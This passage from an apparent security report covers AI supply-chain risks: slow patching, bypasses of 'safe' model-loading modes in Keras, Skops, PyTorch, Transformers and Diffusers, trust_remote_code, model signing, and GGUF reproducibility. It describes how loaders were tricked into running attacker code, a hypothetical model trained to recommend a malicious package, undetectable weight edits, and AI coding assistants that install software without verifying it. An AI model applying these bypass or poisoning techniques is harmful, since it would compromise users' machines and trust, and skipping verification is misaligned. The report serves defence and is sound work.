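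AI systems also had more trouble repairing these flaws. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agents and models, and 16 fixed none of the flaws in at least one category. Patches often either stopped the attack or kept the software working, but not both.

### From a mistake to an updated machine

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, collected 890 known flaws in the Python packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. The median time from the first affected release to public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

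Most of that time probably passed before anyone noticed the flaw. Repairs were much faster once people knew. Maintainers fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure and another 28% afterwards, with a median wait of 25 days, or 15 days for critical flaws. They never fixed the remaining 3.1%.

The 25 days therefore apply to roughly a quarter of the flaws. The averages are also a poor guide to small AI projects, because 632 of the 890 flaws are in three large packages: TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library; Django, a framework for websites; and Ansible, a tool for managing servers. One TensorFlow release fixed 117 minor flaws. Unfixed flaws tended to be in less popular packages.

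Users responded more slowly than maintainers. Of 33 projects that stated which package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any change that dealt with a security flaw. Half of the updates that did happen came within 11 days of the corrected release, but that figure leaves out projects that didn't update.

Pinning a package to one exact version can leave users exposed, because the project keeps that version's flaws until someone edits the request. Liu and colleagues found known flaws in 19.8% of exact version requests and 28.5% of looser ones. The second figure is probably higher than the actual risk, because they counted a range as vulnerable if it included any flawed version, and installation software usually chooses the newest version allowed.

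Users can take a long time to install a fix, as Ray's browser flaw shows. The fixed version came out on 26 November 2025. Almost nine months later, on 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies three days to update.

### More reports than repairs

AI systems have since made flaws much easier to find. In *SoK*, a November survey, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count almost quadrupled between January and October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026.

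Only 2,290 of the records from 2026 list an AI system as the finder. Most records do not mention tools at all, so AI's real share is certainly higher, though nobody knows by how much. Of the credits to named finders, 70% went to people or groups with no earlier credit, which fits the idea that AI has opened the work to newcomers.

Individual flaws are not taking noticeably longer to fix. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software makers and gives them 120 days to act. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only 28 repairs. The medians also exclude unfixed flaws, so they do not show the backlog.

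| Programme | How the reports reached maintainers | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 82 (94%) |
| OSS-Fuzz, an older automated tester | Built into the projects' own work | 23,907 | 16,952 (71%) within 90 days |
| syzbot, an older automated tester | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 (26%) within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 (25%) |
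| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 (24%) |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 (5%) |

The figures from Lbath and colleagues suggest that the way flaws are reported matters. A maintainer can deal with one well-documented flaw and a proposed fix in an evening, but may not even be able to work out which reports are real when hundreds arrive in a week. The results for syzbot, which predate language models, show that bulk reporting had this problem before AI made such reporting common.

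But the table does not prove that bulk delivery is the cause, because the programmes tested different software and reported flaws of different severity. The newer totals, including Patch the Planet's 506 of 2,118, also count every report up to November 2026, so some of the unfixed ones may have been only weeks old. A reliable comparison would track each report for the same length of time, as the OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures do.

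Companies that search their own code for flaws have an advantage, because the people who find a flaw can also fix it. Three software makers in the survey released many times more fixes after they began searching this way. Ray, Ollama and most of the other tools in this section are open-source projects that outsiders can search just as easily, and a small project may have no one to handle the flaws that are found.

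A growing backlog is more dangerous if attackers can find the same flaws. Researchers usually keep a report secret for about 90 days, on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in that time. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. Attempted attacks began before the agreed secrecy period ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

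AI could also shorten the time between a fix and an attack. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, wrote working attacks on browser engines within hours of seeing public fixes. Attackers do not yet seem to have become faster. For flaws that CISA lists within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between the record and the listing has been two to five days in every year since 2022. That measure leaves out late cases such as Ray's browser flaw, where attackers targeted machines that had gone months without an update.

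Users therefore need fixes that take little effort to install. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41. Silent updates suit a browser better than a training cluster, whose owner may refuse any change that could interrupt weeks of work.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has made some of this reporting compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents that affect a product. Manufacturers must also inform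 affected users.

The law covers companies outside Europe if they sell there, and open-source software that a company supplies as part of its business. It exempts volunteers who publish code without trying to make money from it. Foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties. They must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, but do not face fines.

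A company that sells a product containing Ray or vLLM is therefore responsible for that product, but unpaid contributors to either project are not. Manufacturers must report a flaw only once attackers are exploiting it, so the reporting duty does not clear a backlog of unexploited flaws. From 11 December 2027, the law will also require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period and to ship products with secure default settings. The requirement for secure defaults could make it much harder to defend a missing login in a commercial product as a design choice.

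## From 2025: flaws in loading modes described as safe

By early 2025, several libraries for loading models had a mode that their documentation described as safe, and companies based security policies on such settings. Many users believed that a mode like this, or a file format with no code in it, made it safe to load a stranger's model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways to bypass the protection in Keras, Skops, PyTorch, Transformers and Diffusers.

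### How a file without code can run code

A safetensors file can leave the model's design to the program that loads it, but a file that restores a whole model has to describe the design too. In Keras's current format, a JSON file lists the model's layers. An entry might contain the name `Dense` (a common type of layer) and a setting such as "64 units". The loader finds the Python class with that name and calls it with that setting to build the layer.

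Pickle works in much the same way. JSON text does nothing by itself, but if a loader accepted every name in it, an attacker could list a function that runs system commands, and the loader would call it. Developers have to decide which names to accept. If the list is too short, models with unusual layers will not load. A long list will probably include something an attacker can use, and even an ordinary function can do harm with the right arguments.

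ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, limits what an attacker can do because its files can describe a model only as a combination of predefined mathematical operations. This restriction also means that many models made with scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, cannot be converted to ONNX. Scikit-learn's documentation describes ONNX as the most secure option but recommends it only for using finished models, not for training them further.

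### What the main libraries and hubs offered

In 2025, five researchers at the Politecnico di Milano compared how five popular libraries save and load models. Their paper, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes formats that restore a complete model from those that require its architecture to be supplied separately.

| Library and format | Restores a complete model? | Protection against hostile files |
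|---|---|---|
| Keras, current format in safe mode | Yes | Blocks Python code stored in the file |
| Keras, older HDF5 format | Yes | None at the time of the study |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes | None, and its developers warn against loading untrusted models |
| PyTorch, unrestricted pickle | Yes | None |
| PyTorch, restricted loader | No, only the weights | Permits a short list of operations |
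| Scikit-learn with Skops | Yes | Asks the user to approve unfamiliar types |
| Scikit-learn with ONNX | Yes, for making predictions | Permits a fixed set of operations |
| XGBoost, JSON format | Yes, apart from some training settings | Stores no code, because all its models share one structure |

Loading only a model's weights shifts part of the risk to the Python code that defines its architecture. If that code comes from the same untrusted source as the weights, the restricted loader provides little protection.

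Most of the hubs in the study relied on the libraries for protection. Of the five, only Hugging Face documented scanning uploaded models. Keras Hub and TensorFlow Hub relied on their standard formats, although TensorFlow's format offers no protection. PyTorch Hub ran Python code from whichever GitHub repository the user chose.

### Keras and Skops

The Milan researchers then looked for flaws in Keras and Skops, the two systems advertised as offering both a complete model and security. Keras's Lambda layers can hold any Python code, which its safe mode, on by default, blocks from loading. Before the study, the CVE catalogue had no entry for safe mode and only one for Skops. The researchers read the source code and found three flaws in each system, all of which let an attacker run code.

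The first Keras flaw, as the `Dense` example suggests, was that a file could name a function from outside Keras as if it were a layer. The loader checked little more than whether the name belonged to a function. Keras 3.9 fixed this with an allowlist of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own.

An attacker needed only Keras's own modules. A model file could call one internal function to switch safe mode off, then another to load a hostile model without protection. A JFrog researcher independently reported part of this problem. The developers responded by accepting only objects that Keras is designed to save and by forbidding several internal functions.

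The third flaw was easy to exploit. Keras still loads files in its older format, and OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) records that Keras ignored safe mode for these files without warning, even when a user had turned it on. Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, declined to fix this. It told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3.

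Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a secure alternative to pickle for scikit-learn models, has users review unfamiliar types before loading a model. In two flaws, the name Skops checked and showed to the user did not match the function it then used. A careful user could approve a harmless type, such as a whole number, and still run an attacker's code. Version 0.12.0 made the name match the function.

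The remaining Skops flaw was in a tool for writing a model's description page. If a file was not in the Skops format, the tool loaded it with a pickle-based method without telling the user. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to permit this explicitly. Hugging Face's scanners would not have detected the mismatched names, because none of them supported Skops files. The site labelled both test files "Safe" several weeks after the flaws became public.

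Keras's developers have had to repair safe mode repeatedly. In April 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) described a type of layer that loads a separate TensorFlow model. Keras loaded this second model even in safe mode, and its code ran when someone used the model. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2547*, version 3.13.2 fixed the problem. In July, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) reported that version 3.14.0 skipped the check on Lambda layers if a program rebuilt a layer without setting safe mode on or off.

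The Milan researchers found that some Keras 2 versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer Keras 3 releases. This suggests that many users had none of the fixes, although download counts do not show what people load with the old versions.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's restricted loader only had to rebuild weights, a narrower task than that of Keras's safe mode, but it still had a serious flaw. CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run code even with the restriction on. According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, PyTorch's official documentation had described this loading mode as safe, so people were using it specifically to avoid such attacks.

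The flaw affected every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6 fixed it and also made the restricted loader the default. Users who had turned the loader on in earlier versions therefore had less protection than they thought. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) dates the public record to 18 April 2025, 79 days after the fixed version came out. Until then, users who had postponed the update had no published CVE to show that it was urgent.

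In January 2026 another flaw in the restricted loader became public. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747*, a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory, potentially letting an attacker run code. The flaw affected versions before 2.10.0, including several in which the restricted loader was the default. A list of permitted functions does not prevent this type of error, because the fault is in how the loader processes the file. Turning memory corruption into a working attack usually takes more skill than putting a function's name in a pickle.

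### How a setting's name affects trust

The Milan researchers also surveyed people who work with AI, recruiting them through social media and professional contacts without mentioning that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. AI was the main field for 33 of them, and cybersecurity for nine.

Participants saw four short scripts for loading a shared model. They rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running each one, and gave reasons for any discomfort.

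| Script | Average comfort | Participants worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, restricted loader off | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, restricted loader on | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

Some of this added comfort is justified, because both settings block well-known attacks. But only four of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity still worried about code execution with Keras's safe mode on, compared with four of the nine specialists. Most participants therefore seem to have thought the setting solved the problem, although the Keras flaws show that it didn't.

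When either library's protection is off, a malicious file can run code, yet far fewer people worried about this in PyTorch. The setting names may be part of the reason, since `safe_mode=False` reads as a warning while `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about what to load. The restricted PyTorch script also came with a note that users would have to get the model's design separately, perhaps from shared code, which may have made the script seem less safe.

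Hubs with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, had a similar effect. Of the 53 people asked, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading models from them.

The sample is too small and informal to show what most practitioners believe. The comparison between settings is more reliable because the same people rated every script. The survey measured only how comfortable people felt, so it does not show whether they load riskier models when a safe mode is on.

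### Custom code and what consent to it means

Unlike Keras, Transformers and Diffusers (a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and sound) handle unusual model designs by running the publisher's own Python code if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. This lets people try a model on the day it is released, before the maintainers have added its design to the library.

The library is meant to stop if a user tries to load a model that needs custom code while the setting is off. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the message from Diffusers, which names the file, links to it and explains how to allow it to run.

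If the user agrees, the library runs the code without isolating it or checking that anyone has read it. Unless the user has pinned a version, the permission also covers whatever the publisher uploads later. Developers usually write the setting into a program once, so the permission applies every time the program runs, perhaps on an unattended server.

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories on five hubs that contain such code, using the hubs' tags and the names of files that the loading libraries look for.

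| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Share of the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.74% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.20% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.65% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% |

The rows add up to 46,097, although the paper's text gives the total as around 45,000. Both figures count some models more than once, because hubs copy from one another. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its repositories in August 2024, which the researchers attribute to a new feature for copying repositories from other sites.

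The number of these repositories created on Hugging Face rose from late 2022 onwards and peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3 that month, and the researchers think people adapting those models caused the peak, but the study did not trace the new repositories to the two releases.

Most of this code is probably not malicious. The researchers scanned it for insecure coding practices and signs of malware. One scanner, Semgrep, found a problem in 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories, most often an unsafe way of loading files. Malware signatures matched 7% of the repositories, but most matches only identified an unusual file type, and the researchers saw no clear evidence of hidden malware. However, turning on `trust_remote_code` gives a malicious publisher the same powers as an honest one, so a user who picks a malicious repository is exposed even though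 attacks are rare.

None of the five hubs isolated custom code while a model loaded. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution by hand, which is practical for 16 repositories but not for two million. PyTorch Hub asked users for permission, and ModelScope warned them only after the download. The researchers found no documented warning about custom code on OpenCSG.

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions about `trust_remote_code` and its PyTorch Hub equivalent to find out how developers understood the setting. Most came from GitHub, and the rest came from Hugging Face and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

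Some developers wrongly thought the setting only let the library read a model's description, or confused it with pinning a version. Others knew that it ran a stranger's code but could not tell which files would run. Several groups wanted to avoid it, including people entering models in competitions that banned custom code. Some copied the repository and edited the files themselves, and then had to maintain that code.

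Many discussions were about ordinary failures, such as a model that would not load, an error message that did not explain why, or a cloud service that would not run custom code. A developer facing one of these failures may turn on `trust_remote_code` to fix it without thinking about security. These discussions cannot show how common each misunderstanding is, because people with a problem are the most likely to post.

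### Code that ran without consent

Users who left `trust_remote_code` off expected that no code from the repository would run. In 2026 researchers showed that this was not always true.

The Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-4372, involved kernels, which are packages of code that speed up particular calculations. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains that the library copied every entry from a downloaded configuration file into memory, including entries meant only for internal use. One of these internal entries could point to a kernel on the hub, which Transformers would download and run without prompting the user. The developers had protected the public version of this entry but not the internal one.

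Transformers 5.3.0 ignores the dangerous internal entries in downloaded files. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. The kernel requirement is stronger because it still applies if an attacker finds another way to specify a kernel. The filter on internal entries is a denylist, and Pluto Security warned that it will protect users only if the developers remember to add every dangerous entry they create in future.

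Sources disagree about who was exposed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, whereas Pluto Security says the flaw began in version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, and exposed only users who had installed an optional package for kernels. The narrower range is more convincing because Pluto Security identified the change that introduced the flaw.

The attack required the optional kernels package, which probably greatly reduced the number of exposed machines. The affected versions had about 232 million downloads before the fix, but the kernels package had only about 1.7 million in the same period. Pluto Security argues that kernels users were especially valuable targets because many run large AI systems on graphics processors. It demonstrated the attack but did not identify any victims.

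Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of Pluto Security's first report, even though an automated filter at the bug bounty platform huntr had wrongly closed that report as a duplicate. The release notes listed a security problem among routine changes, without a severity rating, and the CVE appeared only 81 days later. In late May, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) noted that the flaw affected even organisations that had followed Hugging Face's security advice.

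Diffusers had a simpler design error, which led to three CVEs. The library checked for consent to run custom code when it downloaded a model, but ran that code in a later step. Any difference between the files it checked and the files it later loaded could let code run without consent.

- In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps used different rules to recognise custom code, so a repository could contain a file that the check overlooked and the loader ran.
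- In CVE-2026-45804, the check read the configuration file first and the library fetched the other files in a second request. A publisher could change the repository in between.
- GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) covers three cases in which loading skipped or misdirected the check. One was a model already on the user's disk, which needed no download and so had no check.

The gap between the two requests was only about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on people who did not yet have the files. An attacker could not aim it at a particular person. Zaban and Shani suggest that the owner of a popular repository could still catch some users by repeatedly adding hostile code and removing it moments later.

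Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code, so every route now passes through it. Zaban and Shani had reported the first two flaws on 19 March. They date the release to 30 April, but Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) gives 1 May. The CVEs followed in May, and Zaban and Shani published their full account on 27 July.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects users who agree to run a model's code. In some cases the library reads the model's configuration from one version of the repository but fetches the newest version of its code. If the publisher has just changed the code, the user runs code that did not exist when they agreed. Transformers prints a warning but continues. Users can prevent the switch by pinning the code version. Hugging Face has acknowledged the report.

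### What safe modes still prevent

Safe modes still make attacks harder. Without one, an attacker can use a method that has been public for decades and works on every version of the library. To get past a safe mode, the attacker has to find a flaw or rely on victims who have not installed the latest fix. Exploiting the Transformers flaw also required an optional package, and exploiting one of the Diffusers flaws required luck.

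The behaviour of real attackers supports this view. By autumn 2026, researchers had published several ways to bypass safe modes, but the people behind that season's fake Qwen2 models and the AI agent behind the fake Llama models used methods that the default settings would have stopped.

Official records provide weaker support. OpenCVE shows that the 2025 PyTorch flaw was not on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and gives it a low estimated chance of exploitation. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747*, the record for the 2026 memory flaw, includes a US government assessment that found no exploitation, but the assessment dates from the same week as the record. An attack through a model file may also leave little trace, and the government can add flaws to its list late, as it did with Ray's browser flaw.

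Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated environment that has no passwords or keys and cannot contact outside servers. This takes more work than changing a setting, but it limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

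## From 2025: signing models and tracing where they came from

Running a model in isolation limits the damage it can do, but doesn't show whether it is the model its publisher released. Users can check this with digital signatures, and a common scheme for signing AI models appeared in 2025. Some large publishers now use it, but checking the signatures is still mostly manual.

### Three questions about a file

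A user may want to know whether a file is identical to the one the publisher released, who approved it, and whether the publisher made it as they claim.

A user can check whether a file has been changed by comparing its hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, with a trustworthy copy of the correct hash. If a hub shows the hash next to the file, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

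The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key to show who approved the file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key cannot sign a replacement file in the publisher's name.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the provenance records specified by SLSA, a framework for software supply chains. These records list the system that built a file, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the file's components. For a model, those components would include the training data and any earlier model it was based on.

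Suppose a lab trains a model to recommend a malicious software package whenever someone asks for help with online payments. The lab signs the model with its own key and publishes an accurate record of the training, including the dataset that caused this behavior. The table compares this case with three others.

| Case | Hash shown on the hub | Signature with the lab's key | Provenance record from a trusted build system |
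|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file on its way to the user | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| An intruder on the hub replaces the file and its hash | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| An employee with the signing key swaps the weights after training | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The lab itself trains the model to do harm | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The lab's model passes all three checks because they only compare the file with what the lab released, approved and recorded. An investigator who already suspected the model could still look for the harmful examples in the dataset named in the provenance record.

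### How the OpenSSF scheme works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed its signing scheme with Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the program on 4 April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They pointed out that nothing on hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) followed on 25 June and published the signature format as a standard that other programs could use.

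The scheme works as follows:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and tokenizer files as well as the weights.
2. It puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a key they already hold or by logging in to an account that proves their identity.
4. If the publisher signs through the public service of Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the signature also goes into a public log.
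5. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
6. The user's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher.

If an attacker changes one character in a configuration file, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the signature no longer matches the manifest. The attacker could then sign the new manifest with a different key, so the user has to specify whose signature to accept.

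Sigstore lets publishers sign models by logging in, so they have no long-term key to lose. It confirms the login and issues a certificate for a key that works only briefly. Signatures go into a public log, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, so a lab can monitor the log for signatures that someone else has made in its name.

Hashing was once a practical obstacle for large models. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards, took up to 26 seconds. Their system hashes models on the GPU and was up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline.

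The delay also depends on when the hashing happens. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured it for 140 GB of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, but rereading them all afterwards added 53%. Delay is therefore a weak reason to skip checking a model during download, although a company that checked its stored copy before every use would still face one.

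### Who signs, and who checks

Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue, since March 2025, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models carry a badge on the website. The catalogue includes models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature on that model proves only that Nvidia published this copy, not that Meta approved it.

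HiddenLayer, whose staff help lead the signing project, says that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the standard. There seems to be no recent public count of signed models on Hugging Face or the other open hubs. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signatures on Hugging Face and three registries for other software, but it predates the OpenSSF scheme. It found that requiring signatures increased their number and that providing dedicated tools improved their quality.

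OpenSSF has suggested that hubs sign each upload using the uploader's login and display the result. This would require almost no work from publishers, so signing could spread quickly. However, if an attacker took over a lab's account and uploaded a hostile model, the hub would sign it as the lab's. A stranger who registered a lab's abandoned name might also get valid signatures, unless the hub's signatures distinguished the old owner from the new one. A lab can avoid both problems by signing with a key it stores outside the hub, but it then has to protect that key.

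A signature protects users only if their software checks it. Nvidia's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but users must check the signature separately. According to Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, they have to work out which version of the model the software uses, download that version, its signature and Nvidia's certificate, and run another program. On the report's scale of safeguards, signature checking is therefore *available* to Nvidia's users but not the *default*.

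KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters, has the same gap. Kliukovkin, who contributes to the project, proposed that KServe check signatures while it downloads a model, but in July 2026 the proposal was still under review. Under the proposal's strict setting, a model without a signature would not start, because an attacker who controlled the storage could delete the signature. If a tool that loads models from an open hub refuses unsigned models, many legitimate ones will stop working, but if it accepts them, an attacker can avoid the check.

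Even a strict check can let through the wrong model. An attacker could replace a lab's latest release with an older one that has a known flaw, and the lab's signature on the old release would still be valid. Kliukovkin therefore wants the check to cover the model's name and, where possible, its version.

People increasingly let AI coding assistants install software for them. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested assistants based on several models, including three of the most advanced, on research software that came with signs of its trustworthiness. None ran a command to verify the software before installing it, whether those signs were genuine or forged. The most expensive model cost 70 times as much as the cheapest hosted one and did no better. The paper recommends building a verification step into the program that runs the assistant, because the model does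 not add one by itself.

### When a signature covers only part of a model

Some companies check the weights carefully but treat the small text files that accompany them as ordinary settings that anyone may edit. Those files affect what the model reads and what the user sees. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes how altering only these files changed the output of 15 deployed models. A signature on the weights alone would have remained valid because the weights had not changed. Signing the weights and the accompanying files together closes this gap.

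Earlier attacks show how much security depends on these files. An attacker could exploit the 2026 Transformers flaw with only an entry in the configuration file. November's hostile GGUF models carried their instructions in the chat template. A signature would not have stopped an attacker who was also the publisher. A hash of a GGUF file covers both its template and its weights, but many safetensors repositories keep the template in a separate file.

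The OpenSSF format can cover all of a model's files, but an attacker could still add a file that the manifest does not list. Nvidia's *Signing Agent Skills*, which applies the same format to add-ons for AI agents, says that strict checking should fail in this case. The model's configuration may also make the loading library fetch code from another repository, and the signature does not cover that code.

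### Why provenance records are thin

Far fewer models come with a useful record of how their developers made them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% named a base model (an existing model that the developer had adapted), and 7.1% named the training datasets. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, so the first figure understates how complete the records are. But every trained model has training data, and for most of them outsiders have no starting point for tracing it.

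These labels are also only the publisher's claims. OpenSSF plans to let publishers add details such as the training data and hardware to the signed manifest, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, set out its own approach in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A signature would prevent others from changing these details, but they could still be false. Meiklejohn et al. (2025), in *Position*, propose going further by letting publishers prove certain facts about the datasets they used.

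### Compressed copies that nobody can check

People who run models on their own computers often download a compressed copy instead of the files the lab released. The copy is usually in the GGUF format, with each weight rounded from 16 bits to about four. This rounding is called quantisation, and someone outside the lab usually does it.

The lab's signature can't verify the compressed copy, because compression changes the file's bytes. The person who made the copy can sign it, but they could also sign a copy they had secretly altered. To confirm that the copy came from the lab's original, someone else has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

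In October 2026, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, reported how often the public record makes this possible. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they looked for four things:

- the original weights
- the version of the compression program
- the calibration data, which tells the program which weights matter most
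- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings that the publisher used to build the program

None of the 198 had a complete record. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, and 19 descriptions gave the version of llama.cpp used for compression. The build environment was missing from all of them, apart from a few settings in one description. GGUF has no field for it, so publishers would have had to record it somewhere else.

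The environment matters because processors round numbers differently. Suppose a program calculates 1.23 × 1.01 + 0.003 and keeps three significant digits. If it rounds after each step, the multiplication gives 1.2423, which becomes 1.24, and adding 0.003 gives 1.243, which also becomes 1.24. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.2453, which becomes 1.25. Some processors combine the steps by default and others do not. The compression program makes many such calculations when it chooses how to round the weights, so two honest people can produce different files.

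Liu and Tsai compressed one model on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with a different type of processor. Three of the four compression types produced different files on the two machines. When they changed one compiler setting so that both machines rounded after each step, all four matched. The change made the model's predictions 0.06% worse on a standard measure, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In September 2026, llama.cpp still did not use this setting by default.

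They then tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories. The descriptions gave enough information to rebuild only one. After they added two missing details, the compiler setting and the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched exactly on the Linux machine and five on the Apple computer. The file that never matched came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor of the machine that builds it, and the researchers could not find the right combination.

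Rebuilding also requires the publisher's own calibration data. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one model's calibration data from the same text, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly. When they rebuilt the model with their version, 141 of its 335 tensors came out differently.

For comparison, testers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files. Debian's developers spent about a decade reaching that figure. Much of the variation they removed was in details such as dates and folder names, whereas in compressed models the weights themselves vary.

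But the contrast between 96% and zero exaggerates the technical difference. Debian's figure counts packages that testers rebuilt, while the GGUF figure counts files with a complete public record. Liu and Tsai did not try to rebuild all 198, and their trial suggests that someone willing to guess the environment could reproduce at least three. The result of seven out of eight also does not show how many would succeed with better records, because all four repositories came from one publisher who discloses more than most.

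### What a mismatch can hide

If legitimate copies of a model differ, a small malicious change can pass for a rounding difference. Liu and Tsai estimated that an attacker could make about two million small, evenly spread changes to a model with 1.5 billion parameters before their statistical test could tell them from normal variation. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. They made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers that represent one word, and none of their tests detected it. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

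Exact rebuilding would expose any such change, but checking only a sample of the file would not be a good shortcut. If a model has N blocks of weights, an attacker has altered m of them, and a checker rebuilds k blocks at random, then

chance of finding an altered block ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If the attacker has altered 100 blocks, the checker needs to rebuild about 810,000, or 3% of the model, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the attacker has altered only one block, the checker needs to rebuild 95% of the model for the same chance.

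Liu and Tsai therefore propose that whoever compresses a model sign a list of everything they used. Volunteers could then rebuild the whole file and post the results in a public log, so most users would only have to look them up. The proposal is realistic for new files, since publishers would mainly need to record a few more settings. It would not catch a model designed to misbehave only after compression, an attack that other researchers have demonstrated. The model would have been compressed as the list described, so the rebuilt file would match exactly.

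### Flagged models in other people's code

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, another study from October 2026, looked at whether developers check the models they use. It began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that scanners from the security company Protect AI had flagged, and searched GitHub for their names. It found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project. The names appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories, and 1,239 Spaces also referred to flagged models.

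One of the most popular models judges whether a text is positive or negative. It appeared in 449 repositories, and other developers had adapted it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

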